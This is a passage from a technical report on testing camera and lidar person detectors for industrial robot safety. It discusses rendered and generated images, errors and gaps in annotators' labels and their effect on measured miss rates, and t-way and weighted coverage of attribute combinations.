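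The alternative is an image generator, a network trained on photographs that produces new pictures from a written description or an existing image. Sinha and colleagues explain that a developer can adapt one to a small set of real images, so that its pictures resemble those from the camera that will be used. The developer has less control over the content. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) had ChatGPT describe street photographs and the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw them from the descriptions. They had difficulty controlling how many cars appeared and where.

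Labels are also less certain, because nobody specifies in advance which pixels will belong to which object. A person or a second network has to find the object afterwards. Sinha and colleagues review one system, which generates surface defects for industrial inspection, where this labelling step was the largest bottleneck. The labelling network outlined compact pits reliably but failed on thin, faint scratches. By analogy, a similar network would probably outline a whole generated worker well but have more trouble with a grey glove in front of a grey machine.

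Sinha and colleagues consider it most promising to combine rendering, which provides the labels, with a generator, which provides the appearance. The developer then has to check that the generator has not moved a worker's arm away from its label.

### Adding synthetic cases to training

Training images don't have to look real. They only have to reduce the misses on real test images, which the developer can measure.

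Claims about synthetic training data for detecting street pedestrians have varied. *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) found that detectors trained on synthetic sets did very well on test images from the same set and worse on any others. *MOTSynth* (2021) concluded from a much larger rendered data set that synthetic images could completely replace real ones for training pedestrian detectors. But *ParGANDA* (2023) still used a network to make these rendered images look more real before training on them. Feifel trained his detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

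Research on defect inspection shows more clearly how the benefit of rendered images depends on the amount of real data. In an experiment that Sinha and colleagues summarise, detectors looked for scratches on a glossy toy car. When the researchers trained only on real images and removed more than half of them, performance collapsed. When they added rendered images, performance stayed high with only 10% of the real images, and with half of them it exceeded that of training on the full real set. Training on rendered images alone gave clearly worse results than training on the full real set.

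In another experiment, adding synthetic images to a full set of real ones slightly worsened a scratch detector that already scored 0.995 out of 1. It seems plausible that synthetic images of people, like those of scratches, help most when real images are scarce, as they are for rare cells. The developer should still retest the common cells after adding them.

### People at a factory entrance

The closest evidence to a production hall comes from Basile, Sprute and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data*. They used lidar, which measures distances with a laser and returns a cloud of points instead of a picture. They recorded the real training data on the grounds of a Fraunhofer institute, with the sensor mounted four metres up. They generated the synthetic data in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using scenes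 of three to ten people at pedestrian crossings and on a path.

Basile and colleagues trained the same type of network four times, each on 2,100 point clouds. They tested each one on about 230 real clouds from the entrance area of an industrial site, which did not appear in any of the training data.

| Training data | Average precision | People found in one crowded scene |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
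| Synthetic only | 0.27 | 0 of 6 |
| Half synthetic, half real | 0.54 | 4 of 6 |
| 70% synthetic, 30% real | 0.45 | 3 of 6 |

Mixing synthetic and real data clearly worked better than using either alone, and it halved the labelling work. However, average precision does not measure the miss rate. The network trained only on synthetic data scored higher than the one trained only on real data, yet it detected nobody in the crowded scene.

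The real training data were also a weak baseline, because they came from a single viewpoint and contained few situations with many people close together. Basile and colleagues suggest this may explain the score of 0.10. More varied real recordings might have brought a similar improvement without a simulator.

Basile and colleagues consider 0.54 insufficient for industrial use. They kept recordings from the industrial site out of the training data to isolate the effect of the synthetic data. A factory developer can mount a sensor in the hall and record for a week, so an experiment that trains on such recordings with and without synthetic data would be more useful to them.

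### What KI Absicherung rendered

The largest effort to use rendered people for safety analysis was KI Absicherung, a government-funded German project. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), its 24 partners from industry and research worked on a safety argument for learned perception in cars. They used pedestrian detection as their example.

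*SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) presents a data set of rendered city scenes that uses the project's list of conditions. The data set contains camera images and, for some scenes, lidar data. Each object is labelled with its outline and with two- and three-dimensional boxes, and some images also have pose and body-part labels. Further records describe the pedestrians and their surroundings. Some scenes systematically cover conditions that are safety-relevant or likely to make detection worse. Stauner and colleagues intend the data for studies of coverage and do not claim that the data are complete or free of bias.

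Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, used the project's rendered images and CityPersons to examine six types of detector. He looked at 21 factors that might cause errors and judged that 16 of them did. Four had the most severe effect:

- the share of the person that is hidden
- the proportions of the box around the person, which change when someone crouches
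- the strength of the edge between the person and the background
- the entropy of the image inside the box, a measure of how irregular its brightness values are

The third factor closely resembles the attribute that the company with the blue floor and blue overalls forgot. Another of Smajić's factors, "contrast to background", was among the five that he did not count as causes of error. The two results need not conflict, because his formula for contrast compares how much the brightness varies within the person and within the background. A plain dark overall in front of an equally plain white wall would score close to zero, although the worker stands out clearly. A developer who adds contrast to the attribute model therefore needs to choose the right way to measure it.

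Rendered data make such measurements easy because the exact outline of every person is known. For CityPersons, Smajić had to use a model to estimate how much of each person was hidden. On four rendered examples for which he gives the true values, the model's estimates were off by 5 to 18 percentage points.

His classification relies on reading graphs by eye, so the count of 16 is less certain than it appears. Six factors, including fog, wet roads and lens flare, had recorded values only in the rendered images. He found that lens flare did not limit performance, but the simulated flare may just have been too mild.

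### When a pass on a rendered worker counts

A detector's success in finding a rendered crouching worker is evidence about real ones only to the extent that it fails on rendered and real images in the same cases. Suppose a developer photographs 200 crouching workers and renders a counterpart for each, with the same pose, clothing, light and camera position. If the detector misses 20 workers in each set, both miss rates are 10%, but the workers it misses in the renders may not be the ones it misses in the photographs.

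If the detector misses the same 18 workers in both the real and the rendered images, the rendered images are very informative. Of the 180 workers it finds in the rendered images, it misses only two (1.1%) in the real ones. But if only two misses coincide, which is about what chance would produce, it misses 18 of those 180 (10%) in the real images. That is the same rate as for workers who were never rendered, so finding a rendered worker doesn't help predict whether the detector will find the real one.

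A developer can also compare miss rates cell by cell, without pairs. Rendered images of crouching workers in dim light, for example, should give about the same miss rate as real photographs from that cell. Agreement would be enough to find weak cells or estimate a cell's miss rate, but not to claim that the detector can handle a particular suit or pose within the cell, because the rates can match even if the detector misses different workers in the two sets of images.

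*C-DFF* (2026), a study of driving software, treats good pairing as a basic requirement for paired tests because poorly aligned images exaggerate the difference between real and synthetic. In a hall, the developer could measure the volunteer's pose and the camera position during filming and reproduce them in the renderer.

Both comparisons require real images, but developers most want synthetic images for the cells where they have no real ones. They have to assume that agreement in the cells they can check extends to the others. Factory developers need this assumption less than carmakers do, because they can safely photograph a volunteer lying on the floor beside a switched-off arm. They would need it more for the variety of people and suits, and for scenes that are unsafe to stage with the arm moving.

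### Comparisons of real and synthetic tests

Cheng and colleagues paired 90 street photographs from KITTI with synthetic versions that kept each photograph's layout. They made these versions in three ways. One imitated the style of the CARLA simulator, and the other two used a generator guided by either the photograph's edges or a map of distances. They then counted how often a detector found a nearby object in only one image of a pair. Their illustrated examples are cars, not people.

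For the detector Faster R-CNN, the simulator style gave 215 disagreements over the 90 pairs at the best settings tried for contrast, brightness and sharpness, and the distance-based version gave 592 at its best settings. The worst setting for the simulator style gave 244, so this tuning helped only modestly. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a developer who validates a simulator with one detector would have to repeat the check after switching to another detector.

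The totals combine two kinds of disagreement with very different consequences for safety. If the detector misses a rendered worker but finds the real one, the developer wastes some time investigating. If it finds the rendered worker but misses the real one, the danger doesn't show up in the synthetic test. A safety case should report the number of these second disagreements separately.

Zhi, Du and colleagues tested whether synthetic images can at least identify the best object detector for drone images (*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, 2026). In their first case, four detectors searched for road debris in 76 real images and an unpaired set of 200 generated images. The detectors ranked in the same order on both sets, though only first place was statistically secure.

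All four systems scored lower overall on the generated images, mainly because of false alarms. One system's false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image. Miss rates differed much less, by under six percentage points for each system (calculated from the published counts). This is more encouraging for a safety argument about misses than the overall scores are, but similar rates don't show that the systems missed the same kinds of debris.

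The second case compared four pedestrian and vehicle detectors on real and synthetic images. The detector that scored best on the real images came last on the synthetic ones. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, and one roughly doubled its score. Zhi and colleagues do not establish why, and the scenes in the two sets also differed.

They did compare the synthetic images with real ones of the same five kinds of scene, and found large gaps in content. For example, 81% of the real images of illegal parking had labelled pedestrians, while none of the synthetic ones did. Small objects were also much too rare. The size threshold was set so that a quarter of the objects in each real set counted as small, but in three of the five synthetic sets the share was about 1% or less. A cell-by-cell count would have revealed both gaps before anyone ran a detector.

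A developer can't correct for these differences with a fixed safety margin, because synthetic tests can be too hard or too easy. *Synscapes* (2018) reported that detectors trained on real street images consistently scored lower on synthetic ones. The debris case showed the same pattern, but in the second drone case scores were higher on synthetic images. If synthetic images of workers are too easy, the measured miss rate will be too low.

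### The same answer for different reasons

A detector's results may match well on every tested pair of real and rendered images even though it uses different cues in each. It might find the real worker by his head and shoulders, and the rendered one by an unnaturally clean edge around his body. The results may then stop matching when a rack hides his head.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for this effect in road scenes. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the system's output by a set amount, and treated the altered areas as the evidence the system had relied on. They then compared these areas between real images and their synthetic counterparts, using ten image generators and three systems that steer or identify lanes and drivable road. Similar outputs on a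 real image and its synthetic counterpart were at best a weak and inconsistent sign that the system had relied on similar areas in both.

The study did not include person detection, and Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that its method of finding the decisive areas is approximate. For the cases in a paired test, it hardly matters why the detector found the worker, as long as it found him in both the real and simulated images. The reasons matter when the developer uses the simulator for cells without real images. If the detector relied on different evidence in the real and simulated images of the cells that could be checked, there is less reason to expect its results to agree in the cells that couldn't.

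### What nobody put into the simulator

Rendered images vary only in the ways someone has programmed. For example, SMIRK's simulator had no girls in its catalogue. *CrowdSim2* (2023) mentions rendered data sets for protective equipment and for people who have fallen, which would fill two gaps in street images. But they come from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which is unlikely to include an animation of a worker reaching into a jammed conveyor, and adding new scenarios or behaviour to the game is difficult.

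A simulator can also leave out relevant physics. If a developer models the reflective strips from the car tests as ordinary grey cloth, the rendered strips won't send light back into the camera. The simulator could produce ten thousand workers in safety vests, filling every cell for posture and light, without ever showing this effect. A developer who knows about the effect can add it to the renderer, but probably learned about it from camera images of real vests.

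An image generator learns from photographs, so it can include details that nobody specified. But the developer doesn't know which details it adds or how often, and both depend heavily on the images used to adapt the generator. If those images show only a few people, the generated workers will probably look much like them.

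## How far can the labels in a test set be trusted?

A renderer records exactly where it placed each person in an image, but for photographs a tester has only the boxes that annotators drew. The tester counts a miss when the detector reports nothing that matches a box, so the measured miss rate compares the detector with the annotators, who also overlook people.

### What each label error does to the miss rate

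Testers usually count a detected box as matching a label if the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover together. Under this rule, the effect of a label error depends on what the detector does.

| Label error | The detector reports a person there | The detector reports nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| A person has no label | Counts as a false alarm | The miss goes uncounted, so the miss rate is too low |
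| The box is badly placed | Counts as a miss and a false alarm, so the miss rate is too high | Counts as a miss, correctly |
| A mannequin, poster or reflection has the label "person" | Counts as a success, so the miss rate is slightly too low | Counts as a miss, so the miss rate is too high |
| The label gives the wrong posture or clothing | The success goes to the wrong cell | The miss goes to the wrong cell |
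| An "ignore" region covers a person | Nothing counts | The miss goes uncounted |

A person whom the annotator puts in another class, such as "cyclist", has the same effect as a person with no label.

Annotators mark ignore regions deliberately. *CityPersons* (2017), which introduced the data set of that name, describes them as areas where annotators cannot tell whether a person is present, and groups in which they cannot tell individuals apart. Excluding these regions from the score is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it removes many of the hardest cases. A factory developer should at least report how many ignore regions lie inside the robot's zone.

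Correcting labels can also lower the miss rate. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, relabelled the Caltech street images. The original annotators had drawn boxes around people in some frames, and software had filled in the boxes for the frames between by assuming that people moved in straight lines. People bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes were slightly off. Zhang and colleagues also found unlabelled people and boxes with no one in them. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) later tested one detector on both versions. Its log-average miss rate was 6.45% with the original labels and 4.36% with the corrected ones.

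### How many people have no label

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Several annotators searched each image, and each decision about whether a box contained a pedestrian was based on at least 22 answers. Among clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside the ignore regions, 97 pedestrians had no label and 109 had a badly placed box.

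Penquitt and colleagues conclude that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. People with no label matter more for a miss rate, and they make up about 10% (97 of 993). Among clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, about 4.5% had no label. That figure is probably the most relevant to a robot cell, where workers appear large in the image.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all object classes in four data sets. The number of labelled people in 5,000 COCO images rose from 11,004 to 16,667. In KITTI, the number of labelled pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381, and the number of labelled sitting people from 222 to 1,030. In the Cityscapes validation images, the number of labelled people rose by only 4%.

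The increases overstate the original annotators' carelessness, because COCO allows one box around a whole crowd and about 71% of the objects without a label in KITTI were in ignore regions. Of the 16,219 objects without labels that the team counted in COCO, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels tall and ones on which the annotators largely agreed. Wrong classes were much rarer than missing labels. In a sample of 200 original labels from each data set, the team found between one and six definite errors.

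Missing labels can also change which detector looks best. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, had a mean average precision of 74.7% on those labels and 26.7% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which takes a written prompt, scored 29.2% on the original labels and 39.4% on the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable overall, but on KITTI the new labels reversed the order of these two detectors. YOLOv8-L had probably learned not to detect the kinds of objects that the original annotators left unlabelled.

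### The miss that nobody counts

The worst case is a person whom both the annotator and the detector miss. The test then records neither a missed detection nor a false alarm, so it scores the image as correct.

Suppose a share *e* of the people present have no label. Let *m* be the miss rate measured on the labelled people and *q* the unknown miss rate on the others. Then

true miss rate = (1 − *e*) × *m* + *e* × *q*

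Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true miss rate is uncertain over a range as wide as *e*. For example, suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, 200 of them unlabelled (*e* = 2%), and a detector misses 10 of the 9,800 labelled people. The measured miss rate is 0.1%. If the detector also misses half of the unlabelled people, the true rate is 1.1%, and if it misses all of them, the true rate is 2.1%.

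A high *q* is plausible because a worker who is hard for an annotator to see, perhaps dark and mostly behind a machine, is often hard for a network to detect too. A measured miss rate far below *e* is therefore weak evidence of the true rate. Halving the measured misses from ten to five lowers the true rate by only 0.05 percentage points, while the 200 unlabelled people could still add as much as two points.

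The unit also matters for *e*. An annotator may overlook a worker in one frame and label him in the next, so the share of approaches with no label at all should be smaller than the share of people left unlabelled in individual images. But at ten approaches an hour, PL b allows about one missed approach in a million. A test set whose labels omit one approach in 1,000 could not demonstrate this rate, however many images it contained.

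### When a model draws the boxes first

To save time, many teams let a model draw boxes and ask annotators to correct them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic labelling as a normal part of data pipelines for cars. The pipeline it describes also flags suspected errors and sends them back for relabelling. If both the labelling model and the driving software miss a person, the pipeline may never flag the error.

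Pre-drawn boxes change the annotator's task from searching an image to checking suggestions. A wrong box is easier to notice than a worker without a box, because nothing draws attention to the missed worker. *ECCV Caption* (2022), a paper on image captions, uses the term "model bias" for a similar problem that arises when people see only the candidate labels a model has selected.

Experiments on how people check model suggestions are consistent with this, though they did not measure how often annotators overlooked people. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked a model's readings of emissions tables and tended weakly to report too few of its errors. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators who could see how uncertain a model was about each box corrected its confident boxes less often than annotators who could not. This saves effort if the confidence is justified,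 but a person the model missed has no box, and therefore no confidence value to prompt a second look.

The labelling model may also share the weaknesses of the detector under test. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks on simple image-classification tasks. Even when the networks had different designs and separate training data, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60.

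If two person detectors were correlated to this degree and each missed 1% of people, both would miss about 60 people in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If one detector drew the labels and annotators added none of the people it missed, the other's measured miss rate would be 0.4% instead of 1%. The 0.60 correlation is only an illustration, because it comes from handwritten characters and small photographs, which differ greatly from factory images. Still, the two detectors' errors seem unlikely to be independent.

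### Software that searches for label errors

Most tools for finding label errors run a detector and look for disagreements with the labels. This works well when the detector finds a person the annotator overlooked. In the 2025 KITTI study, one count included 330 pedestrians with a missing or badly placed label. The detector YOLOX recovered at most 186 and Cascade R-CNN at most 260, so they missed at least 44% and 21% respectively. Under looser criteria, up to 66% were missed.

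The 2026 study compared several tools on real errors, and none did better than sorting the detector's unmatched boxes by score. At the best threshold, this method found 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of the boxes it selected were real errors. In COCO, the figures were 51% and 38%. Checking every unmatched box found at least 98% of the errors in each data set, but at most about 2% of those boxes were real errors.

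Correcting labels can also add errors. In the cheapest check in the 2025 study, 11 people were asked only whether the box contained a pedestrian, and the check introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that poor-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed.

In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a draft guide from French transport and aerospace companies, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) point out that teams often assume most labels are correct and check only those where the model did worst. If the annotator and the model both miss a person, the image counts among the model's best results, so this check skips it. Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts also check a representative subset, which gives such images at least a chance of being checked.

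### What two annotators can reveal

If two annotators label the same images without seeing each other's work, their overlap gives an estimate of how many people both overlooked. Suppose annotator A finds 980 people, annotator B finds 970, and 955 are in both sets. A found 955 of B's 970 people, or 98.5%. If A is equally good at finding everyone else, the total is

980 × 970 / 955 ≈ 995

Together they found 980 + 970 − 955 = 995 different people, so the estimate implies that almost nobody is missing from the combined labels (0.4 people before rounding).

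The formula assumes that the two annotators miss people independently of each other. Suppose another 25 workers are in deep shadow, where neither annotator can see them. The true total is now 1,020, and the combined labels omit 2.5% of the people. But A's count, B's count and the overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 995, and it would be the same with 250 workers in the shadow.

The estimate is also too low when some people are merely harder to find. If both annotators find all of 900 easy-to-find people, and each finds a random half of 100 hard-to-find people, then each finds 950 people, with about 925 in common. The estimate is then about 976, but the true number is 1,000.

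The 2026 relabelling can be used to test this on real images. Reviewers confirmed that some of the original labels marked real objects that the new annotators had missed. Dividing the number of these labels by the total number of valid original labels gives the two-annotator estimate of the new annotators' miss rate. Experts also searched a sample of the images for objects that still had no label. The table compares the results for all object classes. The middle column is calculated from the published counts. Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs.

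| Data set | Missed by the new annotators, estimated from the original labels | Missed by the new annotators, according to the expert search |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes (validation images) | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 1.5% | 11.6% |

The two-annotator estimate is lower in every row, and in KITTI it is almost eight times too low. KITTI's original annotators left out difficult regions on purpose, so their labels mainly test whether the new annotators can find easy objects. Part of the gap may also come from ambiguous objects, which the new labels exclude and the experts may have counted. Two annotators in a factory could have a similar problem if their shared instructions tell them to skip unclear figures.

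Close agreement between annotators is weak evidence that the labels are complete. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same images, about a tenth of the Caltech test set, the results differed by a single box. But both people worked from single frames, so neither could have known about a pedestrian who was visible a second earlier but not in the frame being labelled.

### Finding out who was really there

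Independent double labelling is still worth doing, because it catches lapses of attention and needs no new equipment. In the 2025 study, drawing boxes directly took about 44 seconds of annotators' time per box. At that speed, labelling the 7,532 people in the Fraunhofer robot-cell test set a second time would take about 92 hours.

The second annotator has to start from unmarked images. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers may let errors pass because of confirmation bias. In both relabelling studies, annotators saw the earlier marks and added people who had been missed. This finds more people but makes the counts unsuitable for the two-annotator formula. Annotators should also have the whole video, as they did for the corrected Caltech labels, because a worker hidden in one frame may be obvious in the next.

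Staged recordings can reveal shared blind spots because the tester knows how many people are present. If a script puts six volunteers in the cell and the annotators find five, they know they have missed somebody. If a rack completely hides the sixth, the tester can still record him as present but invisible. However, a script contains only situations somebody thought of, and volunteers may behave differently from workers trying to clear a jam.

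A second sensor can count the people present during ordinary work. *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation* (2018) combined a camera with wireless positioning to label pedestrians automatically. At its default settings, the wireless hardware was too imprecise to produce good bounding boxes. A test of completeness needs much less precision, because it only has to show that somebody was in the cell when the annotators labelled nobody. But such a system will miss a visitor who has no wireless device. For cars, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites research that uses drones as reference sensors. A ceiling camera could be the reference sensor for a detector on a mobile robot.

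Different sensors can still fail together, for instance when steam fills the cell. Gottschalk and colleagues used several views of three-dimensional digits as stand-ins for sensors. They found that different inputs reduced the correlation between errors more than separate training did, but did not make the errors independent.

For a cell with one entrance, the best reference is probably a light barrier that logs every entry, combined with staged recordings for rare postures. The log gives *e* per approach. It will undercount when two people walk in side by side, so somebody has to check a sample of entries on video.

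### Wrong postures and full cells

Errors in attribute labels leave the overall miss rate unchanged but can make a nearly empty cell look full. Suppose 20 of 3,000 images show a worker crouching in dim light, and annotators wrongly assign 2% of the other images to the same cell. That adds about 60 images, so the cell appears to contain 80 and to meet a requirement of 50 images per cell, although only 20 belong there.

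The errors also hide the detector's weakness on the cases the cell is meant to test. If the detector misses half of the 20 crouching workers and finds everybody in the other 60 images, the cell's measured miss rate is 12.5% instead of 50%. Rare cells are affected most, because even a small error rate among thousands of ordinary images can put more mislabelled images in the cell than real examples.

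Similar totals do not show that attribute labels are correct. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) sorted pedestrians by skin tone. Paid online workers placed 22% of the people in the training images in the darker group, and the researchers placed 20.5% of the people in the validation images in that group. The researchers acknowledge that both sets of labels could still share a bias. Two sets of annotators could also agree on how many people in the same images are crouching but disagree on which ones.

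For staged recordings, the labels for each volunteer's posture and clothing come from the script. For other images, a developer can check every image in the small cells and remove the mislabelled ones. This does not find crouching workers whom annotators labelled as upright, so the developer also needs to check a random sample from the large cells.

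## How is coverage of attribute combinations counted?

Once annotators have recorded the pose, clothing and surroundings of the person in each image, a program can count the distinct combinations in the data set within seconds. The resulting percentage depends on what the developer decides to count, so the same four images can score 100% or 2.5%.

### An attribute model for the robot cell

The robot-arm example had four attributes. This version adds the visible fraction and the distance from the ceiling camera to the person's head.

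| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose | Upright, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | Workwear, high-visibility vest, full suit |
| Load | None, box |
| Light | Bright, dim |
| Visible fraction | Over 80%, 40–80%, under 40% |
| Distance | Near (under 5.5 m), far (5.5 m or more) |

These values give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. The developer forbids two pairs, lying with a box and lying near the camera. The first rule is the doubtful judgement discussed earlier, since a worker may fall while still holding the box. The second follows from geometry, because the camera hangs six metres above the floor and the head of someone lying on the floor is always more than 5.5 metres away from it. The two rules leave 162 combinations.

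Rules can also combine to exclude a pair that none of them mentions. If workers carried boxes only in workwear, and nobody wore workwear in dim light, nobody would carry a box in dim light. The program therefore has to check whether each pair appears in at least one permitted cell.

### Four images and their scores

Suppose the developer has only these four images:

| Image | Pose | Clothing | Load | Light | Visible fraction | Distance |
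|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Workwear | None | Bright | Over 80% | Near |
| 2 | Upright | Vest | Box | Bright | 40–80% | Far |
| 3 | Crouching | Workwear | None | Dim | 40–80% | Near |
| 4 | Lying | Full suit | None | Bright | Under 40% | Far |

All 15 values in the model occur at least once, so single-value coverage is 100%. For pairwise coverage, the developer counts pairs of values, such as crouching and dim. Each of the four images contains 15 pairs, or 60 in total, but six are repeats. That leaves 54 different pairs out of the 91 that the model permits, or 59%.

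Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the general formula. If Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all permitted ones, then

t-way coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the bars mean "number of". For the four images, this gives:

| Combinations counted | In the images | Permitted | Coverage |
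|---|---|---|---|
| Single values (t = 1) | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Pairs (t = 2) | 54 | 91 | 59% |
| Triples (t = 3) | 79 | 286 | 28% |
| Whole cells (t = 6) | 4 | 162 | 2.5% |

A claim of "full coverage" therefore means little unless the developer states t.

Nine well-chosen images are enough to cover all 91 pairs. Fewer can't, because pose and clothing alone form nine pairs and each image contains only one of them. One such set of nine covers 59% of the triples, but it has no image of someone lying on the floor in a full suit in dim light. The pair count doesn't show that this combination is missing, because the set includes a person lying in a suit, a person lying in dim light and a person in a suit in dim light.

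### Why developers often stop at pairs

Counting combinations of only a few attributes takes less work, and experience with conventional software also supports it. An early summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers six studies of how many factors had to coincide before a system failed. The maximum was between four and six, depending on the study. NIST called this evidence inconclusive at the time, but NIST's *Our Research Program* now reports the same limit of six from thousands of failure reports. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing all t-way combinations is roughly as good as testing everything.

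This is weaker support for pairs than it may seem. NIST bases its case for strong assurance on four-way to six-way combinations, and in the robot cell the six-way combinations are all 162 cells. The evidence from software also varies. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) examined train-control software with deliberately inserted faults. Pairwise tests found 52% of the faults on average, and four-way tests found 60%. Inserted faults may differ from the ones programmers make, but even 60% is far from nearly all.

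Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for learned models. One test is enough to expose a fault in a conventional program that fails whenever two settings coincide. But an attribute model describes an image only roughly, so a neural network may detect one crouching worker in dim light and miss another.

It is also unclear how many factors a typical miss involves. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aimed at diverse tests and did not model how interactions affect a network's behaviour. Some misses may need many factors, because several small drops in a detector's score can add up to take it below a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector scores an easily detected worker at 0.95, and crouching, a full suit, dim light and a partly hidden body each lower the score by 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still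 finds the worker when any three of these are present, at a score of 0.59, but misses him when all four are, at 0.47. A developer could test every pair, and even every triple, without finding this miss. Real scores don't fall in such equal steps, but their drops could still add up in this way.

### Giving some combinations more weight

Pairwise coverage treats a worker lying on the floor in a suit like any other pair and is satisfied with one image of him. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts demand more. Their measure, k-projection coverage, looks at k attributes at a time and ignores the rest, as t-way coverage does. But every value also has a weight, and a combination needs as many images as the product of its weights. If w is the number of images a combination needs and n the number it has, then

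k-projection coverage = sum of min(n, w) / sum of w

where both sums run over all permitted combinations of k values. Images beyond the required number add nothing, so a thousand upright workers can't make up for a missing one on the floor.

In the robot cell, suppose lying and the full suit each have weight 2 and all other values have weight 1. The combination of lying and full suit then needs four images, and the required total for all pairs rises from 91 to 114. The four sample images still contribute 54, so their score falls from 59% to 47%. If every weight is 1, the measure is the same as t-way coverage.

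Cheng and colleagues show how much work this saves with an example of 20 attributes that have three values each. There are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations. For pairs, there are 190 ways to choose two attributes and nine value combinations for each, which makes 1,710. For triples, there are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and 27 value combinations for each, which makes 30,780. The paper mistakenly gives 10,260, which equals 1,140 × 9 and suggests that they kept the nine from the pairs. Their point still holds, since 30,780 is far smaller than 3.5 billion.

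### What training lacks and operation contains

The measures so far compare a data set with everything the model permits. A developer who has recordings from the hall can instead ask which combinations occur there but not in the training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed such a comparison for predicting how a model trained on one data set will perform on another. If T is the set of operational images and S is the training set, the set-difference coverage is

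|Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

where Tᵗ \ Sᵗ contains the t-way combinations that are in T but not in S. Despite the name, a low value is good here. Zero means that training contains every combination seen in operation, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

Suppose the four sample images are the training set, and an upright worker in ordinary workwear carries a box through the far side of the cell in dim light, fully visible. The training set contains each of these six values but lacks eight of their 15 pairs, including a box in dim light and workwear at a distance, so the set-difference coverage is 53%. The measure is useful for finding gaps like these in ordinary scenes.

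The order of the two sets matters. In the reverse direction, 47 of the 54 pairs in training (87%) are absent from the operational image. This only means that training includes situations that this one image doesn't, so it isn't a safety problem.

The measure spares the developer from deciding which combinations are possible, since the recordings show which ones occurred. But if nobody collapsed during recording, the measure won't show that the training data lacks images of collapsed workers.

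### A minimum number of images

One image per combination is rarely enough to learn from or to estimate a miss rate. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) therefore counts a combination as covered only if it has a minimum number of examples. The paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30, which comes from survey statistics and is unrelated to injury rates.

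Asudeh and colleagues work with patterns, which fix some attributes and leave the others open. "Lying, any clothing, any light" is one pattern, and "lying, full suit, dim light" is a more specific one. If the data set has only 12 images of people lying down, the first pattern falls short of 30, and so does every more specific version of it. In the robot cell there are 191 permitted versions. A list of them all would make the useful information hard to find, so Asudeh and colleagues report only the most general pattern that falls short. The developer sees one line, "lying: 12 images", which shows that more images of people lying down are needed.

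Requiring a minimum number of images per combination multiplies the extra images that a higher t needs. In the robot cell, thirty images for every pair require at least 270 images, or thirty rounds of the nine-image set. Thirty images for each of the 162 full combinations require 4,860.

Counting images can also hide a lack of variety. A camera running at 25 frames per second records 30 images of the same crouching worker in just over a second. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between groups that are missing from the data and groups whose images are too alike. For a person detector, it seems better to count different people, or separate times a person approaches, than to count frames.

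### Test sets for pedestrians at Bosch

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, 2020) used pairwise coverage at Bosch to design and extend test sets. In their first example, a child walks into the road at a junction with traffic lights as a car approaches. Of the ten attributes in their model, seven describe the surroundings, such as time of day, fog and shadows on the road, and three describe the person's type, pose and contrast with the background.

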